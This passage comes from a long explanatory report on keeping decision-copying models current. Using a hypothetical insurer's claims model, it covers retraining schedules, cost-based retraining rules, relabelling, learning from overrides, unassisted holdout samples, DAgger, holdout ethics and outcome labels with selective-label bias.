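| Retrain when the error passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold used up 66 to 77 percent of its retrainings before the change, in response to chance fluctuations. ADWIN often missed gradual change. The schedule did better partly because it automatically left about half of its retrainings for the second half of the stream. With repeated switches, the triggers did better than the schedule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

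Rare outcomes also cause problems for triggers. In a set of card payments with 3.5 percent fraud, all the retrainings that ADWIN triggered were false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations. With scheduled retraining, every other run is skipped if preparing a new model takes slightly longer than the interval between runs.

In Dasari's experiments, the choice of policy hardly mattered if the model was also updated slightly after every case. But these experiments assume that a correct label arrives immediately. Most of the insurer's new labels are assisted decisions, so continuous updating would quickly train the model on its own advice.

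Other studies are less favourable to frequent schedules. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compares monthly retraining with retraining triggered by a drift detector, using models that forecast computing demand. The detector led to about half as many retrainings, and accuracy was better for some machines and worse for others. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) finds that models covering many data series can often go longer between retrainings without losing accuracy, and cites savings of up to 75 percent in computing cost. Lee and Zrnic conclude that retraining on the newest data works well when outside change is mild but not when it is unpredictable, because each new model may then fit conditions that have already passed.

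### When retraining repays its cost

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, turn the timing question into a comparison of costs. Their central quantity is

α = cost of one retraining / cost of getting every case in one period wrong

Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer $50 on average. Getting all 10,000 claims in a month wrong would then cost $500,000. If one retraining costs $50,000, including tests and staff time, α is 0.1, and retraining pays for itself if it improves accuracy by one percentage point for ten months.

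They also proved an upper limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If training on one more period's data never changes the error rate by more than L, the best schedule over T periods contains at most

T − √(α / L)

retrainings. With α = 0.1, T = 12 months and L = 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, the limit is two. It is a generous limit. A model retrained in month 6 would be at most 0.6 points better for seven months, a total gain of 0.042 against a cost of 0.1, so in this example even one retraining would lose money.

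Their method for choosing when to retrain uses a simple regression on the records of earlier models to forecast the accuracy of the current model and its possible replacements. In each period, it compares deliberately pessimistic estimates of the total cost of retraining now and of waiting. It had the lowest combined cost of errors and retraining on six of seven datasets and came a close second on the other.

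Their results on Australian electricity prices show why a drift alarm is a poor substitute for a method that accounts for the cost of retraining. When that cost was low (α = 0.1), the best schedule, calculated with hindsight, retrained 5.6 times on average and was 83 percent accurate. Their method retrained 2.5 times and was 75 percent accurate. When the cost was high (α = 0.9), the best schedule never retrained, and their method retrained only 0.1 times on average. One version of ADWIN, a drift alarm, retrained once on average in both cases because it ignores that cost. With α = 0.9, its combined cost was 3.27, compared with 2.78 for a method that never retrained.

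Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, offers a simpler rule. Retrain when

probability of a real change > cost of an unnecessary retraining / cost of keeping an outdated model

If retraining costs $10,000 and using an outdated model until the next chance to retrain would cost $40,000, the insurer should retrain once it thinks a change is more than 25 percent likely. Katz recommends assuming a higher probability around known events, such as a change of policy.

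The insurer has to count only outside change in that probability. Katz also suggests fitting a small *shadow model* to recent data and checking whether its predictions differ from those of the model in service. The same caution applies here, because a shadow model trained on assisted decisions would tend to match the model that gave the advice. The insurer should therefore train it on unassisted decisions.

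### Choosing and correcting the old labels

A *window* is the stretch of past data used for training. In *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026), a model with a window of 2,000 cases adapted more slowly after a change than one with a window of 100, but eventually performed better. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes testing whether enough data have accumulated since the change, instead of using a fixed window length. If all past data are kept, labels that the model influenced make up a smaller share of the training data, but so do decisions that follow the new practice after a rule change.

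Besides using a window to select labels by date, the insurer can weight them by how each decision was made. It might give unassisted decisions full weight, assisted ones less, and machine-made ones none. After a change caused by the model, the insurer could combine unassisted decisions from before the model was introduced with the few made since.

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, give a reason to drop machine-made labels. They model a college that adds the previous year's applicants to its training data each year, using its own admissions model to label most of them and people to label a few. Applicants learn what gets people accepted and improve their applications accordingly. The model accepts more of them and records them as qualified, so the next model accepts even more. In their theory, the acceptance rate rises every year. With one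 human label for every twenty machine-made ones, it approached 100 percent on several datasets. Customers who learn which claims an insurer pays automatically could have a similar effect. But dropping the machine-made labels would leave the insurer with no data on claims that only the model decides, so it would need people to decide some of those claims without the model's help.

After a rule change, people can also decide old cases again under the new rule. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, give the example of heart failure, where labels from ten years ago may no longer fit current definitions. They point out that relabelling corrects the data but doesn't remove what a model learned from the old labels, so the hospital may also have to retrain the model.

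Often only some of the old labels need checking. If a rule that flagged payments above 5,000 now flags those above 3,000, only payments between the two amounts change category. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) describes a system that compares the old and new rules and finds the records that the difference could affect. It relabels these automatically where it can and sends unclear ones to people. In tests it rechecked 14.7 percent of the old records and caught 94.6 percent of those affected. An update took 179 seconds, compared with 993 for relabelling everything and retraining from scratch. The method needs a written rule, so it can't help when adjusters become more cautious without a rule change.

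### Adjusting only the final probabilities

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so about 30 of every 100 claims given a probability of 30 percent lead to an investigation. If a model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are generally too high or too low, adding one constant to all its internal scores may correct them. This takes far less data than refitting the model.

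Ma and colleagues found that their frozen score ranked students well but overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys. With 250 new labels, refitting the whole score lowered its AUC by about 0.04. Adding a constant left the ranking unchanged and did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions. The constant brought the probabilities within a chosen margin in 76 to 88 percent of repetitions with 1,000 labels, and in 92 to 100 percent with 2,000.

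Monitoring can help decide which repair to use. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a study in which Davis and colleagues monitored a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, their method led to one full retraining and two recalibrations, and kept the model better calibrated than annual retraining did.

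For the insurer, adding a constant would account for a general change in leniency but would not teach the model a rule that applies only to certain claims.

### A new rule on water damage

In month 7, the hypothetical insurer tells adjusters to investigate every water-damage claim whose photographs suggest a slow leak, for example by showing mould. The old reasons for investigating still apply. Adjusters used to pay 70 percent of water-damage claims at once and would now pay 50 percent at once, so the right label has changed for 20 percent of these claims.

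The insurer receives 1,000 such claims a month and hides the model's advice on a random 100 of them. At the end of month 12, it has 600 unassisted labels from before the change and 600 from after it. Suppose earlier trials show that a model trained on 600 correct labels still gets 4 percent of claims wrong for lack of data, and that this error rate halves whenever the number of labels doubles. The model gets a claim wrong when its decision differs from the one adjusters would now make without advice.

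| Training data | Labels that fit the new rule | Extra cost | Claims the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past 12 months, unchanged | 1,080 of 1,200 | None | About 12% |
| Since the change only | 600 of 600 | None | About 4% |
| Past 12 months, with the 600 old claims relabelled | 1,200 of 1,200 | $4,200 | About 2% |

In the unchanged 12-month window, only 120 labels are out of date, but they all concern slow leaks. The training data for these claims has 120 labels for paying and 120 for investigating, so the model gets about half of these claims wrong. This adds 10 percentage points to the error rate, on top of the 2 points from lack of data.

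Relabelling requires someone to read 420 of the 600 old claims. Adjusters had already investigated the other 180, which keep their labels because the new rule only adds a reason to investigate. Reading the 420 takes 70 hours at ten minutes each, and costs $4,200 at $60 an hour. The readers should not see the model's output, the original decision or what happened later. If the old photographs are unclear, leaving the claim out is better than guessing.

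At $50 per wrong decision, training on the relabelled data saves $1,000 in the first month compared with using the window that starts at the change. The advantage shrinks as new labels arrive, so with monthly retraining the insurer would need about eight months to recover the $4,200. Relabelling at the end of month 8 would have been much more profitable. The insurer then had only 200 labels from after the change, and a model trained on them gets about 12 percent of claims wrong. Adding the 600 relabelled claims would have reduced this to 3 percent and saved $4,500 in the first month.

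If the insurer also trains on the other 900 claims a month, which adjusters decided with advice, the old model's recommendations would affect the new model. The old model still recommends paying slow-leak claims, and its advice changes the adjusters' decision in 60 percent of disagreements. Of the 200 slow-leak claims in a month, adjusters investigate all 20 that they decide without advice but only 72 of the 180 that they decide with it. The records therefore contain 92 investigations and 108 payments, and a model that picks the more likely decision would still recommend paying slow-leak claims.

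Counting each unassisted label twice would only just tip the balance, by 112 to 108. Giving those labels a much larger weight, or leaving out the assisted ones, would be safer. Recalibration would not solve the problem either. It could make the model select half of all water-damage claims for investigation, but the added claims would be those that looked most suspicious under the old rule, whether or not they showed signs of a slow leak.

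### Learning from overrides

An adjuster who overrules the model has clearly not just accepted its advice, so overrides look like unusually good training data. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose using clinicians' overrides in this way. Reviews have found that clinicians override between 46 and 96 percent of computer alerts about medication, which hospitals usually treat as a failure of the software. Singh and colleagues instead sort overrides by cause:

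| Why the clinician overrode the advice | What to change |
|---|---|
| Knew something about the patient that the system did not | Give the system that information |
| Disagreed medically, with the same information | The recommendation |
| Had no time or staff to follow it | Nothing, and leave the override out of training |
| Had to follow a local protocol | Record the protocol in the system |
| Lacked the skill or confidence to carry it out | Offer support and keep the recommendation |

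Clinicians don't record these causes, so the system has to infer them from patterns. Singh and colleagues are especially concerned about lack of skill. If 35 of 50 clinicians decline to start a suitable heart drug because they have never prescribed it, a model that counts every override equally will stop recommending it. They call this *suppression bias*. Their remedy is to estimate each clinician's skill in the relevant field, from 0 to 1, and give each response a weight of

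β₀ + β₁ × skill

The result depends heavily on the two constants. Suppose the 35 who decline have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.9. If the weights work roughly like votes, β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1 give 10.5 votes against the drug and 15 for it. Raising β₀ to 1 gives 42 against and 28.5 for, so the model again drops a good recommendation.

The skill estimates also risk being circular. The system rates clinicians as skilled when their behaviour fits its current estimate of good treatment, then learns mostly from those clinicians. An expert who is right to disagree may lose influence. Singh and colleagues therefore want to check the finished model against patients' outcomes. They also warn that clinicians can't override a recommendation the system has stopped making, so there may never be evidence that dropping it was a mistake. They have not yet published test results for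 the method.

Overrides are a biased sample of the model's mistakes, even when every override is correct. The insurer's adjusters would disagree with the model on 20 claims in 100 if they decided without seeing its advice, but they override only 8 when they see it. Suppose 10 of those 20 claims contain an obvious problem, such as an altered invoice, and the other 10 contain a subtle one. Adjusters might override the model on 7 of the obvious cases but only 1 of the subtle ones. A successor trained on these overrides would learn mainly about obvious problems, although the model makes just as many mistakes on subtle ones.

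The insurer could use the claims with hidden advice to estimate how often each kind of disagreement still leads to an override when adjusters see the advice, and weight the overrides to compensate. Each override on an obvious claim would count as 10/7 of a label and each one on a subtle claim as 10 labels, so one adjuster's mistake on a subtle claim would have the effect of ten wrong labels. If adjusters who see the advice always accept a certain kind of mistake, there are no overrides of that kind to weight.

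## Keeping a sample of decisions made without the machine

Adjusters who haven't seen the model's suggestions can still catch mistakes that they would always accept if the model suggested them. The most direct remedy for labels that the model has influenced is therefore to keep collecting labels from an *unassisted sample*, a random subset of cases that people decide without the machine. Some papers call it a *holdout set*.

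### How the sample works

Paul Christiano describes a version of this in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. The system acts on its prediction of what a person would tell it to do, and a small random share of cases (0.001 percent in Christiano's example) also goes to a person. The person's answer, which may arrive long after the system has acted, becomes training data.

At the insurer, the procedure could run as follows:

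1. The model decides a claim, and the software stores the decision.
2. The software then draws a random number that selects one claim in 50.
3. An adjuster receives a copy of each selected claim as it stood when the model decided it. The copy leaves out the model's decision and everything that happened later.
4. The insurer carries out the model's decision without waiting for the adjuster.
5. The adjuster's decision becomes an unassisted label.

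Here the model's decision takes effect, whereas the adjuster's did in the earlier experiment with hidden advice. Every customer therefore gets the model's decision without waiting longer. If the adjuster disagrees, the insurer can look at the claim again.

Because nobody is waiting for the answer, the adjuster can spend an hour on a claim and consult a colleague. Christiano counts this as an advantage because it reduces human error. But the label then records her considered judgement, which may differ from her everyday decisions. The insurer can choose either standard but should keep to it, because otherwise a change in the time adjusters spend on each claim will look like a change in practice.

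The selected claims also need their own queue, or adjusters may assume that the model marked them "investigate".

### Why the choice has to be random

The cases that a model meets in use gradually become different from the ones it learned from. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also by Christiano, points out that this gap disappears if any case the system handles may become a training case. Let q be the chance that the software selects a claim, and P(x) the share of all claims that are of kind x. The share of kind x among the selected claims is then

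q × P(x) / q = P(x)

If a tenth of all claims are small leaks, about a tenth of the sample will be too, and the same is true of kinds of claim that nobody has thought to count. This depends on every claim having the same chance, q, of being sampled. A supervisor who picks claims by hand will probably avoid the long files. Picking the claims with the lowest model confidence scores would leave out the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

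After the model decides, the software chooses which claims a person will check. The model can't predict this choice, so it can't behave differently on those claims. Christiano expects this to be more protection than most systems need, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to choose cases. An ordinary random number is enough for an insurer.

The insurer can select claims at different rates if it records the rates. It might select 20 percent of claims above $50,000 and 2 percent of the rest. It then weights each label by 1/q, where q is the selection rate for that claim, so the label on a large claim counts 5 times and the label on any other claim counts 50 times.

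Random selection is of little use if the adjuster has seen the model's output some other way. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post about the same idea, therefore adds that people must produce the labels without any influence from the system. A commenter pointed out that if several organisations each hide only their own system's predictions, their systems can still learn from people influenced by the other systems. An adjuster who can't see the insurer's model may still see a fraud score from an outside supplier, or ask a chatbot, so the insurer has to remove those influences from the selected claims as well.

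### What 200 claims a month can show

With 10,000 claims a month, a 2 percent sample contains 200. At ten minutes each and $60 an hour, reading them costs $2,000 a month. If adjusters agree with the model on 80 percent of the sample, the margins of error are:

| Sample | Claims | Margin of error for an 80% agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| All claims, one month | 200 | 5.5 points either way |
| All claims, six months | 1,200 | 2.3 points |
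| Small leaks only (a tenth of claims), one month | 20 | 17.5 points |
| Small leaks only, six months | 120 | 7.2 points |

A fall in agreement from 80 to 70 percent between one month and the next is just large enough to distinguish from chance. To confirm a fall from 80 to 77 percent, the insurer would need about seven months of samples before the change and seven after it.

The sample provides little information about rare cases. Suppose a certain kind of fraud occurs in one claim in 2,000, or about five times a month. Six months of samples would have a 55 percent chance of containing no example of it. The insurer can sample more claims of a kind it knows is rare, but not of a fraud that nobody has recognised. Even if adjusters agreed with the model on all 200 claims in a month, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 1.5 percent, which is 150 claims a month.

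Random selection does not correct errors that the adjusters share. If none of them notices inflated repair bills, the sample will record those bills as deserving payment. Christiano accepts that even a system that predicted people perfectly would fail wherever those people would have failed.

The insurer also has to keep the sample apart from its other labels. If it adds the 200 unassisted labels to 9,800 machine-made ones and weights them all equally, the human share p is 0.02, and by the lag formula, halving an error takes 34 rounds of retraining. If it trains on unassisted labels alone, p is 1, but a single month's sample is far too small to train a good model. The insurer would have to combine many months of samples, or use the sample only to recalibrate the existing model.

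### When one decision leads to the next

The model's decision on one claim doesn't affect which claim the insurer receives next, but a car's steering determines what its cameras see a moment later. The NVIDIA team's car therefore had to learn how to recover from mistakes, and recordings of good driving were not enough because they seldom showed this.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", that asks the expert about the situations the learner itself gets into:

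1. An expert performs the task, and a first model learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The model performs the task.
3. The expert labels every situation that the model reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The developers add these labels to all the earlier ones, fit a new model to the whole set, and return to step 2.

After the last round, they keep the version that performed best in tests.

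Ross and colleagues compared the guarantees for the two approaches. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and a model that plainly copies the expert makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. Over the whole task, the model's cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

T² × ε

The chance of a first mistake at some point is up to T × ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With 100 steps and a mistake rate of one in 1,000, the limit is 10. For DAgger, after enough rounds, the limit is

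u × T × ε

plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the mistake rate in the situations that the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always put things right at a cost of 2, the part that grows with T is only 0.2 in the same example. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T and DAgger's guarantee is no better.

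Plain copying and DAgger were both tested in a racing game, with a person supplying the correct steering. The track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Plain copying did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labels per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did.

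Later theory has narrowed the gap. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed plain copying with a training measure that heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to what the expert did. They proved that its error can then also grow in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the model can represent that behaviour. Without further assumptions, asking the expert during training cannot improve on this. However, they measured the expert's work in complete demonstrations. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that if the work is measured in labelled situations instead, asking the expert during training can beat plain copying when mistakes are easy to correct.

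Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, trained a robot arm to push objects aside and reach a target. With 26,373 labels, it succeeded in 87.8 percent of attempts when the labels covered situations the learner had reached, and in 66.7 percent when the same number of labels came only from the teacher's own runs. The teacher was a program that could see every object, so its labels cost almost nothing and were always consistent. Human experts are slower and less consistent.

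For a decision with a single step, such as whether to pay or investigate a claim, T is 1 and DAgger has no advantage over plain copying on a random sample of current claims. But some claims take several steps, and the model might request more photographs, then query the repair bill, then decide. An adjuster who handles such a claim from the beginning may never reach the point where the model went wrong. The insurer should give her a copy of the claim at a point the model has reached and ask her what she would do next.

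*ASkDAgger* (2025) notes that DAgger also needs continuous input from the teacher and that letting a half-trained model perform the task can be unsafe. Newer versions query the teacher less often. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests help only where several models disagree or the task seems likely to fail. Another method, in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), sends its queries to the expert in one batch after a run ends. The same paper mentions a version that monitors the expert's behaviour for changes, which is closer to the insurer's problem. All of these methods choose cases deliberately, so their labels are useful for training but give a biased estimate of the model's overall accuracy. An insurer that collects such labels still needs a random sample to measure that accuracy.

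### How large the sample should be

A larger sample makes the next model more accurate, but it also means making more decisions without the machine. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2023), Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues calculated the best sample size for medical risk scores, which predict what will happen to a patient rather than what a doctor will decide. As with the blood-pressure warnings, successful treatment can make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. To avoid this, they propose leaving a random group of patients without scores and training the next score on that group alone.

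They don't accept patients who received a score but no treatment as a substitute, because doctors had reasons for not treating those patients and the group therefore isn't random. For the same reason, the insurer can't use the claims on which adjusters ignored the advice panel.

Suppose the scores will serve N people in all, of whom n go without one. The total cost is

k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost per person with a score trained on n people. As n grows, the first part rises and k₂ falls. If k₂ has the simple form c + a/n, the total is smallest at

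n = √(a × N / (k₁ − c))

With four times as many people, the best holdout set is only twice as large, so its share of the population halves.

This assumes a fixed interval between updates. A larger health service can also benefit from updating more often. If it updates the score r times a year and holds out n people each time, its yearly cost has three parts, ignoring constant factors: r × n for the people without a score, N / n for errors caused by limited data, and N / r for drift between updates. All three equal N^(2/3) when r and n are both N^(1/3), so if the population N grows eightfold, the cost only quadruples. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that a holdout set can achieve this rate if drift is gradual and the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n. If the service never updates the score, or updates it on patients whose treatment the score has influenced, the cost grows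 at least in proportion to N.

To estimate the best size in practice, they propose the following steps:

1. Take N from the expected number of patients, and k₁ from the records of patients treated without a score.
2. Train scores on samples of several sizes, and estimate the cost per person that each would lead to.
3. Fit a curve of the form a × n^(−b) + c to these costs, and calculate the n with the lowest total.
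4. Test one more sample size, chosen to reduce the uncertainty about the best n as much as possible, and repeat from step 3.

A second version replaces the fixed curve with a flexible statistical one and stops when another test is unlikely to lower the cost much. In simulations, the first version was more precise when costs followed the assumed curve but misleading when they didn't. If it is unclear whether the curve fits, the paper suggests running both versions and preferring the flexible one if the results disagree. It also advises erring toward a larger holdout set, because the cost can rise faster when the set is too small than when it is too large.

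The example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. It assumes a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, so N is 400,000. The first version gave a recommended holdout of 10,271 women, or 2.6 percent of the pregnancies, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. The flexible version gave 13,313, or 3.3 percent. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size hardly matters. The cost curve came from artificial data made to resemble the original patient data, which were not public.

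The percentages don't carry over to copied decisions, but the balance between the two costs does. Take the insurer's water-damage claims, of which there are 12,000 a year. The error rates in the earlier example amount to 24 / n for a model trained on n correct labels. A wrong decision costs $50 and an unassisted label $10. If the insurer retrains once a year on labels collected just beforehand, the yearly cost in dollars is

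10 × n + 50 × (24 / n) × 12,000

The lowest total is $24,000, at n = 1,200, where labels cost $12,000 and errors cost another $12,000. With half or twice as many labels, the total is $30,000. The model still decides every claim, so the sample itself costs only the adjusters' time. If practice is stable, the insurer can reuse old labels and collect fewer new ones. The medical calculation leaves out this possibility.

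### Withholding the machine from some people

In medicine, a holdout set means that some patients go without a tool that would probably help them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that every alternative harms everyone a little, because the score becomes less accurate for the whole population, whereas a holdout set harms mainly the people in it. They admit that this argument fails where it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. In those settings, doctors have to work with a less accurate score.

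A lower total cost may still fall unfairly on particular patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024), which two members of the team wrote with others, discusses this problem. Medical trials usually rely on *equipoise*, meaning that doctors don't know which treatment is better, but a holdout set can't be justified this way. If the score is known to help, the patients without it can expect worse care, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to use it at all. A doctor who has a useful score is also obliged to consider it, so many clinicians would probably refuse to let a random number decide which of their patients get one.

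Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to choose the patients:

| Who goes without the score | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen patients, without asking them | They represent the whole population | They don't know that the doctor lacks a score that others receive |
| All patients of randomly chosen hospitals or districts | Everyone in one place gets the same care | Care depends on where people live, and a few districts may not be typical |
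| Volunteers | They agree and can withdraw | They are probably untypical and too few |

Doctors will probably object least to choosing whole hospitals, because no doctor then has to use the score for one patient and ignore it for the next. A trial in Wales did something similar with a model that predicts emergency admissions, introducing it to primary care in stages, in random order. Chislett and colleagues argue that consent can't justify serious harm to volunteers, and that a model trained on untypical volunteers may harm other patients.

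They think the answer depends on how much harm withholding the score could do. A Scottish model called SPARRA estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and family doctors treat its monthly score as one consideration among many. Withholding it would probably do little immediate harm, so they consider a holdout set defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, which can be life-threatening. They call a holdout set for this model a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent, although an inaccurate score would also do the most damage there. They add that holding patients out without their consent could weaken trust in the health system.

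A model that copies decisions can often avoid this dilemma because it needs only a person's independent decision, while a score that predicts outcomes needs patients whose treatment it has not affected. A hospital can treat a patient with the machine's help and later ask a second radiologist to read a copy of the scan without it. This works only if the recorded data contain everything the second person needs to make the decision. A colonoscopy recording shows only the places where the first doctor pointed the camera, so another doctor can't decide afterwards where to look. For such tasks, the hospital has to switch the machine off for some real examinations, which raises the ethical objections again.

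### People who rarely decide

If the model handles almost everything, the adjusters who label the sample may be out of practice. The evidence on lost skill is mixed, but people surely need some regular practice. Christiano proposes sharing a few reviewers among many machines, so that each reviewer makes careful decisions every day even though each machine seldom needs a human decision. The insurer could give all 200 sampled claims each month to two adjusters instead of spreading them over forty.

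The labels would then depend heavily on those two people. Suppose adjusters' rates of agreement with the model typically differ from the average by 5 points. With two adjusters, the margin of error on a month's agreement rate is about 9 points instead of 5.5, and having them read more claims would reduce it only slightly. With ten adjusters, the margin is 6.4 points, and each reads 20 claims a month, about one per working day. Twenty claims may be too few to maintain their skill, so the insurer could also give each adjuster some ordinary claims to decide without the model.

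### When nobody does the work any more

The insurer may eventually have no working adjusters, so it can record their work before they leave. The record should include everything the adjuster saw, the decision, the reasons for it, and the claims on which colleagues disagreed. SF Express and Airbnb both gathered this kind of material while their staff were still handling cases.

Recordings of experts at work, like the laps of expert driving in the racing game, don't show what to do in situations that only the model gets into. The insurer should therefore also run the model on real claims while the adjusters are still employed, and ask them to label the situations it reaches. Even a complete archive ends when the adjusters leave, so it can't show how they would have responded to a fraud invented two years later.

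The insurer can pay a panel of outside experts to decide new cases. By 2026 there was a large market for such work, mainly for training general-purpose AI models. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board, listed 4,968 openings on 5 December 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150. Reviewing 200 claims a month, at ten minutes each, would cost about $1,700 at the median rate and $5,000 at the top of the range. SmarterArticles' *The Redundant Expert* (2026), a blog post, describes platforms that recruit doctors, lawyers and bankers, some for more than £100 an hour.

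The Chinese platforms Siriser, owned by Alibaba, and Xpert, owned by ByteDance, pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan for whole tasks that can take hours, such as drafting legal advice or assessing a company's profitability, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). In June 2026, China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to do more data labelling. Robotics companies also buy recordings of manual work, because robots can't learn hand movements from the internet, and a staffing app pays people to wear a camera while they work, according to Komando's *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (2026).

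These reports show that experts can be hired and roughly what they cost. None describes a company paying a panel to label a random sample of its own model's cases, so there is little evidence of how well this would keep a copying model up to date.

The people available may also not be the ones the insurer needs. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees among those who train AI. A laid-off adjuster knows how her company handled claims when she left, while a graduate may never have handled a claim. Payment per task rewards speed, and panel members working at home can ask a language model for the answer, as many crowd workers already do.

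The insurer can reduce these problems by giving the panel its current rules in writing, having each member decide alone, and paying by the hour. It can also mix the same 100 old claims into the panel's work each year, with different members reading them each time. If the panel pays 70 of them one year and 85 the next under the same rules, its standards have probably changed. But that comparison can't show which year's standard is right. Once nobody handles claims for a living, the insurer has no current practice to check the panel against, and the panel's answers depend on whom the insurer hires and what instructions it gives them.

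## Training on measured outcomes in place of copied decisions

An insurer that no longer trusts its supply of human decisions can train the model to predict whether a claim was fraudulent instead of what an adjuster would do. The model then learns from *outcome labels*, which are based on what later happened, not on what a person decided. If investigators prove that a customer staged an accident, the label is "fraud", regardless of who chose to investigate.

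A model trained on outcome labels can become better than the adjusters at recognising fraud, because a fraud they would have missed is no longer labelled as a claim that deserved payment. But this works only if some later event shows whether the claim was fraudulent and someone records the result soon enough to be useful.

| Copied decision | Possible outcome label | When the label arrives | What it leaves out |
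|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate a claim | Investigators prove fraud | Weeks or months later, for investigated claims only | The annoyance to honest customers |
| Grant a loan | The borrower repays | Years later, for granted loans only | Whether the loan was good for the borrower |
| Call a scan abnormal | A tissue sample shows cancer | Days or weeks later, if a doctor takes a sample | The harm of treating a growth that was no danger |
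| Remove a post | Usually none | Never | Whether a post breaks a rule is itself a judgement |

### What an outcome leaves out

A fraud model produces a probability, and the insurer still has to turn it into a decision. It should investigate a claim if

probability of fraud × amount saved > cost of investigating

Suppose a model estimates that a $3,000 claim has a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent, so an investigation saves $300 on average. The investigation costs $200 in staff time, and managers put the annoyance to the customer at $50, so the insurer should investigate. If managers later raise that $50 figure to $150, the insurer should pay the claim without investigating. The model doesn't need retraining, but a model that copies human decisions would.

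The drawback of training on outcomes is that someone has to assign a number to everything adjusters used to weigh without mentioning it. An adjuster might pay a recently bereaved customer quickly, or investigate a small claim because a dishonest repair shop is involved. Training a model only on proven fraud doesn't reward either decision.

Outcomes can also arrive late. If loans run for five years, the newest complete repayment records describe people who applied five years ago. A bank can use missed payments in the first six months as an earlier label, but some borrowers who make those payments default later.

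That faster label is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the organisation wants to know. Proven fraud is a proxy too, because investigators miss some frauds. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common view that a risk model should get as much data as its developers can find. Suppose 5 percent of claims are fraudulent in each of two cities, but investigators prove 80 percent of the frauds in one and 40 percent in the other. A model trained on proven fraud and given each claim's city will rate claims from the first city as twice as risky as claims from the second. It will predict proven fraud better than a model without that information, but actual fraud worse.

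### The fraud nobody looked for

When an insurer pays a claim at once, nobody investigates it, so the claim gets no outcome label. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label.

In many settings, labels are missing for the harsh decisions. The Minneapolis Fed's *who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* gives the examples of a refused loan and a defendant held in jail before trial. Nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid or the defendant would have come to court, so people notice only the lenient mistakes, and this may push decision-makers towards harshness. At the insurer, labels are missing for the lenient decision, which is not to investigate, so a department that rarely investigates will appear to have very little fraud.

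The distortion can be large. In an example from *Hidden Tails* (2026), 18 percent of cases are harmful and the rest are harmless. The decision-maker sees the outcome of 95 percent of the harmless cases but only 4 percent of the harmful ones, so fewer than 1 percent of the cases with a known outcome are harmful.

Without further assumptions, the known outcomes are weak evidence about the other cases. If the insurer investigates 2,000 of 10,000 claims and proves 600 frauds, the true share of fraud could be anywhere from 6 to 86 percent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the problem gets worse if the person who selected the cases noticed something that the database doesn't contain, such as hesitation in a customer's voice. An exact estimate requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, selection was unrelated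 to the outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected.

Retraining on the selected cases can make a model's predictions more and more confident. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the model accepts only one kind of applicant, and all of them turn out well. Retraining on accepted applicants alone then moves the model to the most extreme setting its developers allow, because the training data contain no counterexamples.

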